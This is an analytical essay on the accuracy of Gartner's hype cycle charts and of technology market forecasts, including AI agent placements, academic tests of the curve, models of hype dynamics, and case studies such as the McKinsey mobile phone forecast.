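Many companies keep a configuration management database, which records their servers and software and how these depend on one another. These databases go out of date quickly, and vendors now offer AI to keep them current. *Hype Cycle for AI in ITSM, 2026* (Matchett, Laske and Shetty, 2026) lists this use of AI among the newest of 23 technologies for running IT services. Ankita Hundal, the analyst for the entry, rates its potential benefit as high and its market penetration as below 1%, and warns that there is little evidence that it consistently improves accuracy.

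Pollock and Williams interviewed analysts about how entries on the hype cycle come about. Each point on the curve has an owner, who starts with numbers such as estimates of market penetration and financial forecasts. Errors in market-size forecasts can therefore carry over into the hype cycle. The owner also considers vendor briefings, examples of use, conversations with clients about their plans, press coverage and Google Trends. No formula combines these sources, and one analyst described the final decision as a "judgment call".

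Part of the evidence comes from vendors, who have products to sell. Hundal's entry names seven vendors as examples, and one of them, Faddom, offers the whole report on its website. The analysts told Pollock and Williams that they need a certain cynicism to see through vendors' claims. One also admitted that it was human nature to think the things you study are more advanced than they are, and so to move the points along the curve too quickly. Less experienced colleagues felt they had to move their points every year, sometimes without real evidence that adoption had increased.

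At Gartner, the analyst who owns a technology's point on the chart proposes its position and defends it in calls and meetings, where colleagues demand evidence even when it is hard to find. The lead authors have to gather points from owners in neighbouring fields, which one lead author compared to "herding cats". An analyst who owned four or five of the 25 or so points on one chart estimated that 50 or 60 people typically argue over a chart, and as many as 400 over the largest. These are one person's estimates, but they fit the long list of contributors in the published reports.

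Debate on this scale should catch one analyst's excessive enthusiasm for a technology. It is less likely to catch enthusiasm that the whole firm shares, because the analysts listen to many of the same vendors and clients. The interviewees say that the best argument wins, and none of them mentions tracking whose earlier placements proved correct.

After the chart is published, Gartner's advice depends on the client's appetite for risk. Gartner sorts companies into Type A (aggressive), Type B (moderate) and Type C (conservative). Fenn found that companies could immediately say which they were, sometimes placing the product department in A and the IT department in C. Type A companies might try a technology as new as the AI-assisted register to get ahead of competitors. Analysts would usually tell the others to stay away unless it seemed likely to transform their business. When software rented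 over the internet was new and heading into the trough, one analyst similarly said that Type A clients could go ahead if they knew what to watch out for, but Types B and C should wait.

The advice to moderate ("Type B") companies is inconsistent. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that they should invest just before the peak. Linden and Fenn put the start of these companies' pilots on the slope, after the trough, which could be years later. In its current public guidance, Gartner avoids the problem by telling moderate executives only to insist on a sound cost-benefit analysis.

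### House rules and what they hide

Analysts add few technologies to a chart each year because space is limited and they want only technologies that matter to their clients. One analyst said the usual number is two, though the 2024 AI chart had at least three additions. A technology they leave out has no position or label, so someone grading forecasts from the charts has nothing to mark wrong.

The analysts' own example of an error of omission is the smartphone. One recalled that they had dismissed it at first and left it off the chart, when many people asked who would pay for one just to make calls. Gartner now tells new analysts to "remember the smartphone". But Gerard points out that the smartphone did appear on the chart in 2006, a year before the iPhone, already on the slope of enlightenment and apparently without ever having been at the peak. Clients therefore heard about it only after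 the early stages, in which a hype cycle is supposed to be most useful. This still counts as an error of omission, since that includes acting too late.

Other technologies stay on the chart for years. Analysts call them "perennial favourites", and a specialist who has built a reputation on one may not want to remove it. These entries crowd out newer ones. They also make the forecasts harder to grade, because the ten labels a technology receives over ten years are not ten independent forecasts.

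To make room, Gartner introduced a maximum stay of three years, according to one of the analysts. This makes its forecasts harder to grade, because a technology that enters with the label "five to ten years" will leave the chart at least two years before its forecast can come true. The public abstract of Gartner's *2026年代理型AI技术成熟度曲线* (2026), a Chinese-language hype cycle for AI agents, gives three to five years as the usual time to move along the curve. Under a strict three-year limit, few technologies would complete the curve on one chart.

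In August 2023, Gartner gave generative AI a label of two to five years, which runs until August 2028. Its June 2024 AI chart gave the technology the same label, which moved the final deadline to June 2029. By 2025, Gartner had dropped generative AI from its chart of emerging technologies, along with seven other AI entries that BigDATAwire listed. Because the two labels have different deadlines, it is fairest to grade them separately.

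A technology's disappearance from the chart doesn't show whether it succeeded or failed. Matchett and colleagues removed virtual support agents from the 2026 chart because they had become a standard feature, which is a success. In 2024 Gartner dropped AI teaching kits from its AI chart for lack of hype, merged another entry into AI engineering, and left data labelling to a different chart. The full reports give these reasons, but the chart alone doesn't. When "big data" vanished from one chart, people in that industry had to guess why.

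The last rule is that points never move backwards. An analyst explained that a reversal would mean admitting a mistake, so when a point is too far along, its owner leaves it there until the market catches up. Readers of the chart can't distinguish this correction from a year in which the technology progressed slowly.

Gartner broke the rule in 2024 by moving cloud AI services backward. Virtualization Review's *Cloud AI Hits Rock Bottom in Research Firm's 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported that these services, which let companies use AI models over the internet, had fallen from the slope in 2023 to the bottom of the trough a year later. Gartner acknowledged that they had "regressed" and attributed this to a wave of new generative AI services, whose users had run into problems with capacity, reliability and fluctuating costs. On this account, the 2023 placement was correct and the market then changed.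 That is plausible, because the new services changed what the category contained, but it did not help clients who had bought on the strength of the 2023 placement.

Pollock and Williams count edge AI, which runs on local devices instead of in a data centre, as a second reversal that year, but the evidence for it is weaker. *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype*, a blog post by the software company Pragmatic Coders, says edge AI was starting to slide into the trough in 2023. Virtualization Review lists it among the technologies at the peak in 2024. But Gartner's own text for 2024 puts it in a group that was about to leave the peak or already in the trough, so if it moved back at all, it did not move far. Another exception came in 2025, when artificial general intelligence moved backwards on the emerging technologies chart, as BigDATAwire noted.

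### The chart as a warning

Gartner's analysts defend the hype cycle as a warning to buyers. Fenn described the original as "an adopter beware type of message", and another analyst said its main purpose was to remind people how risky early investments are. But Fenn also thought that the serious threats to a company's survival probably came from moving too late. Linden and Fenn advised companies neither to buy a technology because it is in fashion nor to ignore one because it has gone out of fashion.

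This is good advice whether or not any forecast is accurate. Linden and Fenn called the chart a useful educational tool, but recommended other methods for deciding which technologies to pursue, such as scorecards that rate them against each other.

The general warning about hype could stay the same from year to year, but clients pay for the placements, which Gartner updates annually. A cautious company is meant to hold back when a technology is at the peak and start looking at it when it reaches the slope. If the analysts move a technology along too soon, clients will start looking when they should still be holding back. One analyst recalled clients complaining that they had bought a technology early because Gartner expected it to move at a certain speed, and that it had then languished. Some large American banks have used the charts to set their innovation budgets. Gartner describes the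 hype cycle as "an objective map", but the small print on the same page says that its publications consist of opinions and should not be read as statements of fact.

### AI agents on the 2026 charts

Gartner (2026) summarised its latest hype cycle for artificial intelligence on 1 October. The main theme is control, as companies now worry less about whether they can build with AI than about what their systems are doing and how much they cost. Gartner considers AI observability one of the most consequential entries. These tools detect when an AI system fails silently or gives a plausible wrong answer, and Gartner says the market for them is still immature.

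Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* (2026) places agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, at the peak of inflated expectations. The year before, Gartner (2025) named AI agents one of the two fastest-advancing technologies on its main AI chart. The evidence for the 2026 placement includes a survey of technology executives, in which 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. These were the most ambitious adoption plans for any emerging technology in the survey. Gartner adds that most deployments are narrow and that fully autonomous agents are not ready for most corporate uses.

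These figures are hard to reconcile with the stages as Linden and Fenn defined them. In their scheme, adoption is almost nil at the peak and under 5% at the start of the slope, so at 17% agents would already be on the slope. Even if only a third of the organisations that still plan to deploy agents within two years do so, adoption will pass 30%, where the plateau begins, leaving hardly any time for a trough. Gartner could reply that a narrow deployment isn't the kind of adoption that matters, but then the 17% doesn't measure progress towards the plateau, and the placement depends on the analysts' judgement of the mood.

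## Whether technologies follow the hype cycle

With every hype cycle chart, Gartner claims that technologies in general rise, fall and recover along the same curve, that its analysts have placed each one correctly, and that their estimates of the years left before the plateau will prove correct. Any of these claims can be wrong without the others. For example, if AI agents go into general use without ever falling into a trough, it could mean that some technologies don't follow the hype cycle, or only that Gartner put agents at the wrong point on it in 2026.

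Academic researchers have done little to test these claims. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) found few studies, most of which only tried to confirm that hype cycles exist. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (Campani and Vaglio, 2014) reported that researchers had so far had little success in verifying the cycle. Part of the difficulty is that many technologies excite people who then lose interest, but the cycle also requires interest to return, and that recovery is harder to find.

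### What became of the technologies on the charts

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, photovoltaic generation, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they also counted news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure users' interest. After comparing these counts with Gartner's procedure, they strongly criticised the procedure and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model, so that analysts would have something to measure.

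This was mainly a test of Gartner's placements. Three technologies are too few to show whether technologies in general follow the curve, and photovoltaics is an odd choice because solar cells had been in use since the 1950s, so the charts could cover only a late part of their history. Seven years was also too short to check most of the time estimates. An estimate of "five to ten years" on the 2003 chart could not be fully checked until 2013. Of the "two to five years" estimates, only those from 2003 and 2004 had expired by 2009.

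Six years later, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology data and reported "incongruences" in the company's reports. They used the same 46 technologies, years and three cases as the earlier study, so their paper adds little independent support.

In 2016 Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures, did a broader review of the charts Gartner had published since 2000 and found that few technologies had followed a recognisable hype cycle. Icon Ventures says the predictions held up "not that well." *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary of Mullany's lessons, adds that many technologies died, others progressed unnoticed, and some problems took much longer to solve than expected. He also found that Gartner had failed to spot most of the important technologies early, which would count against it even if every technology on its charts had followed the curve.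 But their importance was easier to see in 2016 than in 2000.

The best-known figures come from The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), which extended Mullany's work using Gartner's placements and some calculations of its own. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Many others come into wide use without the boom and bust. Of the technologies that fall into the trough, about six in ten never recover.

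If four in ten technologies that enter the trough recover from it, and a fifth of all technologies complete the whole path, then at least half of all technologies enter the trough (40% of 50% is 20%). This assumes that both estimates cover the same technologies. On these figures, busts are common and most are not followed by a recovery, so the left side of Gartner's chart describes technologies better than the right side.

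Dahlen (2025) is more pessimistic, writing on a personal blog that only 31% of technologies at the peak ever reach mainstream adoption. The post gives no method, so its figure deserves much less weight than The Economist's.

### Why the charts are poor evidence about the curve

Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that it was hard to say anything definitive about the hype cycle because the data are "vibe-based". Another problem with using Gartner's charts to test its curve is that analysts have to put every technology somewhere on the line, so they can't show one that took another route. Gerard similarly complains that the cycle has no empirical basis and makes no allowance for technologies that don't follow it.

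The smartphone, which first appeared on the slope in 2006, illustrates the difficulty. It may never have had a peak of inflated expectations, which would make it a counterexample to the curve, or Gartner's analysts may have missed the peak, which would be an error in placement rather than in the curve. The charts alone can't show which explanation is right, but newspapers from the period might.

Disappearances are harder to interpret, since a technology may leave a chart without having failed, because it matured, was renamed or reached the three-year limit. Counting every disappearance as a failure will make the hype cycle look less accurate than it is. Suppose that 100 technologies enter the trough, 40 visibly recover and 60 drop off the charts. If 15 of those 60 matured under another name, the failure rate is 45%, not 60%. The accuracy of The Economist's six-in-ten figure therefore depends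 on how its journalists classified such cases.

Counting only the technologies that stay on the charts would bias the result the other way. Analysts have a reason to keep the ones that are doing well or that clients still ask about, so the failed ones drop out of the sample. To avoid both mistakes, a researcher has to take everything on an old chart and find out separately what happened to it.

### Big data and the missing arrival date

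In August 2014, Gartner expected big data, the storage and analysis of data sets too large for ordinary databases, to take another five to ten years to reach the hype cycle's plateau, according to ClickZ's *Convergence Analytics and the 2014 Gartner Hype Cycle* (2014). The predicted window ran from August 2019 to August 2024.

By 2015 Gartner had dropped big data from the chart, at least four years before the forecast period began. Gartner therefore could not confirm or revise the forecast in later editions.

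The forecast gives a predicted date, but there is no official date of arrival, so a grader has to choose one. That date will depend on whether the grader counts companies that analyse data on that scale or companies that buy products sold as "big data". The second count will give no date if the name went out of fashion first. Graders could therefore honestly report either a hit or a miss.

The same problem affects Gartner's June 2024 forecast that composite AI would be standard within two years, a deadline that passed only this summer. The forecast looks good if a language model connected to a search engine counts as composite AI, but poor if the system must also contain something like a hand-written set of logical rules. Gartner could have avoided the argument by publishing resolution criteria, rules fixed in advance for what counts as a prediction coming true.

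Gartner has also been inconsistent about how long technologies take to move through the whole cycle. It currently says three to five years, adding that "some fall off along the way". But its analyst Mark Raskino, who wrote a book on the hype cycle with Jackie Fenn, gave a range of 10 to 30 years in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. For example, he said customer relationship management, the systematic tracking of a company's dealings with its customers, took about 20 years to become a norm.

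The two ranges don't overlap. If Raskino's range is right, an accurate analyst would have labelled customer relationship management "more than ten years" for its first decade, and a client who relied on three to five years would have planned for it far too early. The two statements may refer to different stretches of the curve, or the typical time may have shortened. Even so, a claim that allows anything from three years to thirty is very hard to refute.

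### What to count as hype

Researchers who don't want to rely on Gartner's placements need their own measure of expectations. Gartner's vertical axis gives them little help, because Gartner renamed it from "visibility" to "expectations", and the two can move in opposite directions. If an admired start-up collapses in a fraud scandal, for example, newspapers may print more about its technology than ever before, so a count of articles would peak just as expectations fell into the trough.

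People search for a technology because they are curious, worried or looking for a supplier, and have less reason to search for the name of one they use every day. A decline in search volume may therefore mean disillusionment or familiarity. Publications and patents, which Campani and Vaglio used, mostly record the interest of scientists and engineers.

Different groups of adopters get excited about a technology at different times. Shi and Herniman cite research finding that innovators and early adopters pay more attention to technical publications, while late adopters follow the mainstream media. Mentions of a technology could be falling in journals while still rising in newspapers, so a researcher who counted both could place it either before or after its peak.

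Alkemade and Suurs (2012), whose work Shi and Herniman describe, collected several thousand public statements about biofuels made in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and recorded whether they expressed positive or negative expectations. They found signs of hype cycle dynamics in all three of the biofuel technologies they studied. This is better evidence for the curve than Gartner's charts, because nobody had placed the technologies on the curve beforehand. But it comes from one industry in one country. All three biofuel technologies could show the pattern even if only one in five technologies in general does, particularly if researchers tend to study fields where they already suspect hype.

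### A boom and bust from talk alone

Even where expectations do rise, fall and recover, the technology itself may have little influence on the pattern. *Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which people exchange information about a new technology. Expectations in the model soar and collapse even though it does not include the product's quality.

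In the model, enthusiastic pieces of information enter a public pool at an average rate λ. The number of pieces in the pool represents the strength of collective expectations. Experts take out and read one piece at a time, starting with the one that has waited longest, at an average rate μ, which is higher than λ. They return a piece to the pool as if it were new if it is still enthusiastic, and discard it if it has turned sceptical. In the simplest version, a piece turns sceptical once it has waited longer than a fixed time T, because by then the technology's flaws have had time to emerge.

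Suppose 10 pieces arrive each week, the experts can read 30 a week, and a piece turns sceptical after 10 weeks. At first the pool is small, so the experts read every piece while it is still enthusiastic and put it back. Nothing leaves the pool, so expectations grow by 10 a week and the queue gets longer. Once the pool holds 300 pieces, a new piece waits 300/30 = 10 weeks, long enough to turn sceptical.

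| Week | Pieces in the pool | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Enthusiastic information starts to arrive |
| 30 | 300 | Newcomers now wait long enough to turn sceptical |
| 40 | 400 | The experts reach the first sceptical pieces, and the fall begins |
| 55 | 100 | The experts have discarded all the sceptical pieces, and the pool starts to refill |
| 85 | 400 | Second peak |

The delay between week 30 and week 40 produces the crash. Trouble is already building up, but the experts are still reading older, enthusiastic pieces and putting them back. When they reach the sceptical ones, they discard 30 a week while only 10 arrive, so expectations that took 40 weeks to build up fall by three-quarters in 15. In general the drop from peak to trough is μT (here 30 × 10 = 300), so more patience (a larger T) makes the crash bigger.

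Hashemi and colleagues' model lets enthusiasm turn into scepticism but never the reverse, so some disappointment is built in. The model also has no plateau: left to run, it repeats the same boom and bust every 45 weeks indefinitely, and Hashemi and colleagues consider only one round. They didn't fit it to the history of any real technology. The model shows that delayed scepticism is enough to produce the left side of Gartner's chart, but not that it usually does.

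Akiyama, Long and Yoshida showed in *Mirage of maturity* (2026) that social dynamics alone can generate the whole pattern, including the recovery, even if the technology neither matures nor spreads. The recovery matters more to Gartner's customers than the boom and bust, because on the chart it is supposed to mean that products have improved and that companies have learned where to use them. If expectations can recover without any such improvement, a buyer may learn nothing about the product from seeing enthusiasm return.

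Much of Gartner's own evidence is open to this mistake. According to The Irish Times, the firm judges confidence in an innovation by press coverage, clients' enquiries and stock market activity. All three would rise in a purely social recovery. Adoption is a better check, although companies can also adopt a poor product out of enthusiasm.

### Adding technical progress

*Modeling Hype*, presented in 2026, models the technology itself as well as expectations about it. It uses system dynamics, a method for simulating quantities that feed back on one another. In the model, expectations follow perceived performance, but media attention amplifies them. Adoption funds further investment, which improves the technology quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches its performance limit.

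In the first simulations, expectations overshot and disappointing performance slowed adoption, then expectations and adoption recovered as the technology got better. The depth and timing of the trough depended strongly on how sharply the media reacted, how slowly people revised their expectations, and how fast the technology improved. The simulations are preliminary, and the modellers have not yet calibrated them to industry data.

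Here the recovery does mean the technology has matured, as Gartner says. Yet the expectations curve has the same general shape as the one in *Mirage of maturity*, so nobody can tell from the curve alone which process produced it. Fitting the curve more closely wouldn't help. Hashemi and colleagues mention earlier equations by Silvestrini and co-workers that can be fitted to any existing hype pattern but don't address where hype comes from.

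Independent measurements of performance can distinguish between the two explanations. For example, investors might return to a new type of battery that they had abandoned. If its cost per unit of storage has halved since the trough, the recovery probably reflects real progress. If its cost, capacity and lifetime have not changed, the investors have changed their minds for some other reason.

### How soon anyone can spot a peak

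Even if every technology followed the curve, placing one near the top would be difficult, because a dip in enthusiasm may be the start of the fall or only temporary. Hashemi and colleagues used a method from statistics to work out how well an observer could do at best. The observer watches a noisy stream of information and raises an alarm when the stream seems to have slowed for good. An observer who wants fewer false alarms has to wait for more evidence, so recognises the real peak later.

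When the average time between false alarms is long, the average delay in recognising the peak is roughly the natural logarithm of that time, minus 1.5. Both are measured in units that grow longer as the data get noisier. With a false alarm every 100 units, the observer recognises the peak about 3.3 units late by the exact formula. With one every 1,000 units, the delay is about 5.4 units. Cutting false alarms tenfold lengthens the delay by only about two-thirds.

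But Gartner's analysts, unlike this observer, don't know in advance how noisy the data are or how large a slowdown to look for, and they publish once a year. Some of their errors around the peak are therefore unavoidable. A fair test would compare their placements with those a simple statistical rule could have made from the same information.

### The hype cycle as a rule of thumb

Defenders of the hype cycle can accept nearly all of this. Fenn has called it "a mirror held up to reality", and points out that tulips and railways had booms and busts long before computers existed. A rule of thumb that sometimes fails is still worth having if it stops some managers from buying in a panic and others from writing off a useful product after one bad year.

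The Economist's figures give some support to the first half of that advice, the warning about early enthusiasm, but less to the second half. Railways recovered from their bust but tulip prices did not, and a buyer can't tell from the curve whether a technology will recover. Suppose a company can spend $100,000 on a technology in the trough, and the money will pay off only if the technology recovers. At a 40% chance of recovery, the payoff has to be at least $250,000 for the company to break even on average. A manager who took the curve literally would assume that the technology would eventually recover, and so would accept any payoff over $100,000.

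Waiting for the trough to pass before adopting a technology can also put a company at a disadvantage. Many technologies come into wide use without a bust, so the company may still be waiting after its competitors have installed the product.

A fall after the peak is also not enough to support the rule. Anything after a peak is lower by definition, and a technology charted because it is unusually fashionable will tend to be less fashionable a few years later even if nobody has been disappointed. Evidence for the hype cycle would have to show that the fall is larger than the decline expected anyway, and that technologies that go through it do better afterwards than similar ones that were never hyped.

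A fairly lenient test would be enough for the time estimates. It would compare all the technologies that Gartner labelled "two to five years" in a given year with all those it labelled "five to ten", define the target audience for each technology, and measure what share of each group had reached 30% adoption five years later. If the first group did clearly better, the labels would contain useful information even if most of the dates were wrong. Hashemi and colleagues put Gartner's output at around 100 hype cycles a year, covering about 1,900 technologies, so a single year's charts contain more than four times as many forecasts as Bryce verified in its whole study.

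## Forecasts of market size and adoption

Market-size forecasts are easier to grade than positions on the hype cycle because each one gives an amount and a year. The difficulty is finding out what the amount includes. Some of the best-known failed forecasts are also hard to trace to an original document. One popular story used to mock analysts for their poor foresight misstates the outcome by more than the analysts' forecasts missed it.

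### How analysts build the figure

Gartner describes its method on the page that advertises its market forecasts. Analysts build a model of one market segment, list the factors that drive it and make an assumption about each. They draw these assumptions from surveys, published data, industry contacts and conversations with clients. A standard forecast contains two years of history and five years of projections, broken down by quarter, region and industry.

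Underneath the detail there are four steps. The analyst defines the market, estimates its present size, chooses a growth rate and compounds it:

F = M × (1 + g)^n

Here M is the market's size now, g is the annual growth rate, n is the number of years, and F is the forecast. Real models usually let g change from year to year, but the arithmetic works in the same way. This is what happens to a market worth $10 billion today:

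| Annual growth | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $25 billion | $62 billion |
| 25% | $31 billion | $93 billion |
| 30% | $37 billion | $138 billion |
| 35% | $45 billion | $201 billion |

If the estimate of a market's current size is 20% too high, the ten-year forecast will also be 20% too high, but an error in the growth rate compounds. Raising the annual rate from 25% to 30% multiplies the ten-year figure by (1.30/1.25)^10, or 1.48. For a market that starts at $10 billion, that adds about $45 billion, yet few analysts could say with confidence which of those two rates a young market will follow.

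The growth rate in a market forecast comes from surveys of buyers' plans, guidance from vendors, or comparison with an older product, and the first two tend to reflect what buyers and vendors hope will happen. Past sales are little help in a new market, since two years of data allow only one year-on-year comparison. Gartner says clients use its forecasts to check their own and to validate business plans. If analysts used those clients' plans to form their assumptions, agreement between the forecasts and the plans is little evidence that either is right.

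### What counts as the market

In February 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that the world would spend $6.15 trillion on information technology that year. IDC's forecast for information and communications technology, published the same month, was $4 trillion (Minonne and Siviero, 2026). Gartner's figure is 54% higher, although IDC's category sounds broader. Both could be right, because the two firms define the market differently.

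One firm can also publish two figures for what sounds like the same market. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Will Pass $300 Billion by 2026* (2022) put spending on AI-centric systems at nearly $118 billion in 2022. Erdine's *Worldwide AI spending will reach €300 billion by 2026* (2022) reported a wider IDC measure of the AI market that came to more than $450 billion for the same year, nearly four times as much. The difference came from how the market was defined rather than from forecasting error.

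A forecast can become impossible to grade if the definition of the market changes before the due date. Suppose a firm forecasts $50 billion of "smart home" sales, counting thermostats and door locks, and later adds televisions to the category. Sales reach $30 billion under the old definition and $80 billion under the new one. The firm can say that the market beat its forecast, while a critic can say that it fell 40% short. If the firm has stopped publishing the old count, outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

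### Markets that fell short

In January 2000, at the peak of the dotcom boom, Gartner forecast that online trade between businesses would grow from $145 billion worldwide in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004. That is a fiftyfold rise in five years, or about 119% a year. At half that growth rate, the 2004 figure would have been about $1.5 trillion, a fifth as much. By March 2001, a year into the crash, Gartner had cut its 2004 forecast only to about $6 trillion.

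Along with the Gartner and Giga forecasts, Information Age printed one from Jupiter, an internet research firm, that online trade in the United States alone would reach $6.3 trillion by 2005. US Census Bureau surveys put American electronic commerce at roughly $2 trillion in 2004, including orders sent over older private networks. Jupiter's forecast was about three times that amount, so it was too high unless online trade tripled in a year.

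No comparable count exists for the whole world, so Gartner's and Giga's errors are less certain. Gartner would have been right only if other countries' online trade had exceeded $5 trillion, over two and a half times that of the United States, which was then the leader. Giga's forecast of $4.4 trillion is less extreme but still looks too high.

In 2010 Hans Vestberg, the chief executive of the network supplier Ericsson, forecast 50 billion connected devices by 2020. Cisco, another supplier, gave the same figure in a white paper a year later. The research firm IoT Analytics counted about 21.7 billion in 2020. Of these, 11.7 billion were things such as meters, cars and speakers, and the rest were mainly phones and computers. In 2013 Gartner forecast 26 billion devices by 2020, excluding phones, tablets and PCs, which was more than twice the 11.7 billion that IoT Analytics counted.

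Cisco started from 12.5 billion devices in 2010 and assumed that the number would double every five years, a fairly moderate growth rate of about 15% a year. If that starting figure had been right, actual growth would have been below 6% a year, which seems implausibly slow for a decade in which smartphones spread around the world. Cisco probably overestimated both the number of devices already in use and how fast it would grow.

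The main problem with metaverse forecasts is defining the metaverse. Gartner (2022) predicted in February of that year that 25% of people, or about two billion, would spend at least an hour a day there by 2026 for work, shopping, education, social contact or entertainment. Campus Technology's *By 2026, 1 in 4 People Will Spend at Least 1 Hour* (2022) quoted Gartner's definition of the metaverse as a "collective virtual shared space" that people could enter from any type of device.

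On a loose reading, an ordinary social network on a phone might qualify, in which case the prediction was already nearly true when Gartner made it. But Gartner analyst Marty Resnick explained that people were still doing these things in separate environments and would eventually do them in a single one. No such environment exists as of December 2026. Even Roblox, one of the largest virtual worlds, had about 150 million daily users in late 2025, under 2% of the world's population. Taken at face value, the 2022 prediction was clearly wrong.

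Two larger metaverse forecasts are for 2030. Citi estimated in March 2022 that the market could be worth $8 trillion to $13 trillion by then, and McKinsey wrote three months later that the metaverse could generate up to $5 trillion in value. "Could" and "up to" make both forecasts nearly impossible to refute, and McKinsey's "value" is not the same as sales. The early signs are poor. In 2024 Meta's headset and virtual-world division lost nearly $18 billion on sales of about $2 billion.

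### The 900,000 mobile phones

The best-known forecast that was too low is one McKinsey supposedly made around 1980 for AT&T, the American telephone company. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* gives the usual version, in which McKinsey forecast 900,000 mobile subscribers in the United States by 2000 and advised AT&T that the technology was not worth pursuing. In this account, the actual number was 109 million, so the forecast was 99% too low.

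Accounts of McKinsey's phone forecast for AT&T differ. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, from the business newsletter So What?, gives 900,000 phones as the size of the world market. *IT predictions that really work?* (Jinfo, 2010) attributes a global estimate of one million to Motorola, which made the handsets. *Punditry, Innovation, & Solutions* (2010), by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, includes the McKinsey forecast on a slide and cites only a 2007 article in the history magazine American Heritage. The newsletter's version closely follows an October 1999 article in The Economist, which also cites no document. McKinsey's study does not seem to have been published.

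The forecast of 900,000 American cellular subscribers by the turn of the century may be genuine. Craig McCaw, who owned a small cable television company, came across it in an AT&T document in 1981, though it is unclear whether AT&T's own staff or its consultants produced the number. Cellular licences were selling for about $4.50 per inhabitant of the area they covered, and McCaw thought this was a bargain and borrowed money to buy them. Eight years later his company paid the equivalent of $350 per inhabitant for a rival's licences.

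When companies first applied for licences in 1982, the conventional estimate of the market was about five times the McKinsey figure. According to Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, a case study from the late 1980s, the estimate came from a trial that AT&T ran in Chicago from 1979 with 2,000 paying customers. It was that 2% of the population would eventually subscribe, or 4.6 million people in a country of about 230 million.

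Davis's chronology also undermines the claim that AT&T left the cellular business because of bad advice. In 1979 AT&T offered to build systems covering 70 cities within five years, and in 1982 its subsidiary received the first licences. AT&T lost the business on 1 January 1984, when the settlement of the government's antitrust case broke up the company and gave its cellular operations to the new regional telephone companies. A low forecast may have made AT&T more willing to give up those operations, but it had not refused to enter the market. It returned to the business in 1994 by buying McCaw's company for $11.5 billion.

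Early forecasts of US mobile phone adoption were far too low. The country had a million subscribers by 1987, already more than the 900,000 forecast for 2000. Many early estimates put the number below one million in 1990, according to the trade paper RCR Wireless News. Internet News' *Wireless Broadband Changing Face of Telecom*, citing government statistics, reported about 5 million subscribers in 1990 and nearly 110 million in 2000. By then about 39% of Americans had a mobile phone, nearly twenty times the conventional estimate of 2%.

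### Did the phone market keep doubling?

The business book *Exponential Organizations* retells a broader criticism of analysts by Khosla. In its account, he collected forecasts for the mobile phone industry at two-year intervals from firms such as Gartner, Forrester, McKinsey and Jupiter. In 2002 they forecast average growth of 16% a year, and the market doubled over the next two years. They forecast 14% in 2004, 12% in 2006 and 10% in 2008, and the market doubled again each time. The book concludes that the experts were off by a factor of ten.

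That comparison is between growth over one year and growth over two. A forecast of 10% a year means 21% over two years, so even if the market had doubled, it would have grown about five times as much as forecast. The book also does not identify the reports behind the averages, so outsiders cannot check them.

The reported outcomes are easier to check, and they are wrong. Nearly 900 million people had mobile subscriptions at the end of 2001, according to the research firm Strategy Analytics, quoted by Internet News. Four doublings would have produced more than 14 billion subscriptions in 2010, twice the world's population. ITU (2011), the UN agency for telecommunications, reported growth from under 1 billion to just over 5 billion over the whole decade.

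ClickZ's *Mobile Subscribers Increase Worldwide* gives the ITU's average growth rate for 2000 to 2008 as 24% a year. Doubling every two years requires 41%. For the later years, FRED's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in World*, a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 41.7 subscriptions per 100 people in 2006, 59.7 in 2008 and 76.6 in 2010. With population growth added, the figures compare as follows:

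| Two years from | Analysts' forecast, compounded | Growth according to Khosla | Growth in subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 35% | 100% | About 54% (at the 2000–2008 average) |
| 2004 | 30% | 100% | About 54% (at the 2000–2008 average) |
| 2006 | 25% | 100% | About 47% |
| 2008 | 21% | 100% | About 31% |

In every row, the analysts' forecast is more accurate than the figure Khosla reportedly compared it with. Sales don't support the doubling either, since IBM's *Go mobile, grow* puts growth in handset shipments at 20% a year from 2001 to 2007, or 44% over two years.

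The weaker charge still holds, because the analysts' forecasts were too low every time. Strategy Analytics expected 1.9 billion subscribers by the end of 2006, or growth of about 16% a year, the same rate as Khosla's average for 2002. FierceWireless' *UN says world now has 4b phone lines* reported that the ITU counted 2.68 billion mobile accounts at around that date, so the forecast was 29% too low. In July 2005 Gartner forecast 2.6 billion phones in use by 2009, according to Internet News' *Cell Phones Rising* (2005). ITU figures published by Mobile Europe show about 4.6 billion subscriptions by the end of 2009. People with two subscriptions and one phone explain only part of that gap.

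In the book, the entrepreneur Brough Turner, who had followed these forecasts since the early 1990s, says that analysts always expected growth to taper off after 18 to 24 months. They did not know where the ceiling on the S-shaped curve was. They were right that growth would slow, but they expected it too early. Growth per head fell to about 10% a year in 2011, roughly three years after the forecast of 10%.

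### Wrong winners

A forecast can also be badly wrong about which company will lead a market even when it gets the market's size roughly right. According to *Exponential Organizations*, Gartner forecast in 2009 that Symbian, the operating system on Nokia's phones, would lead the smartphone market in 2012 with 203 million units and a 39% share. It gave Google's Android 14.5%. Sales of Symbian phones were only 2.2 million in the last quarter of 2012, when Android had most of the market.

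Gartner's three-year forecast implied a total of about 520 million smartphones in 2012, 24% below the roughly 680 million that Gartner later counted. That is a respectable result for a new market, but a software company that used the report to decide which type of phone to write for would have chosen the wrong one.

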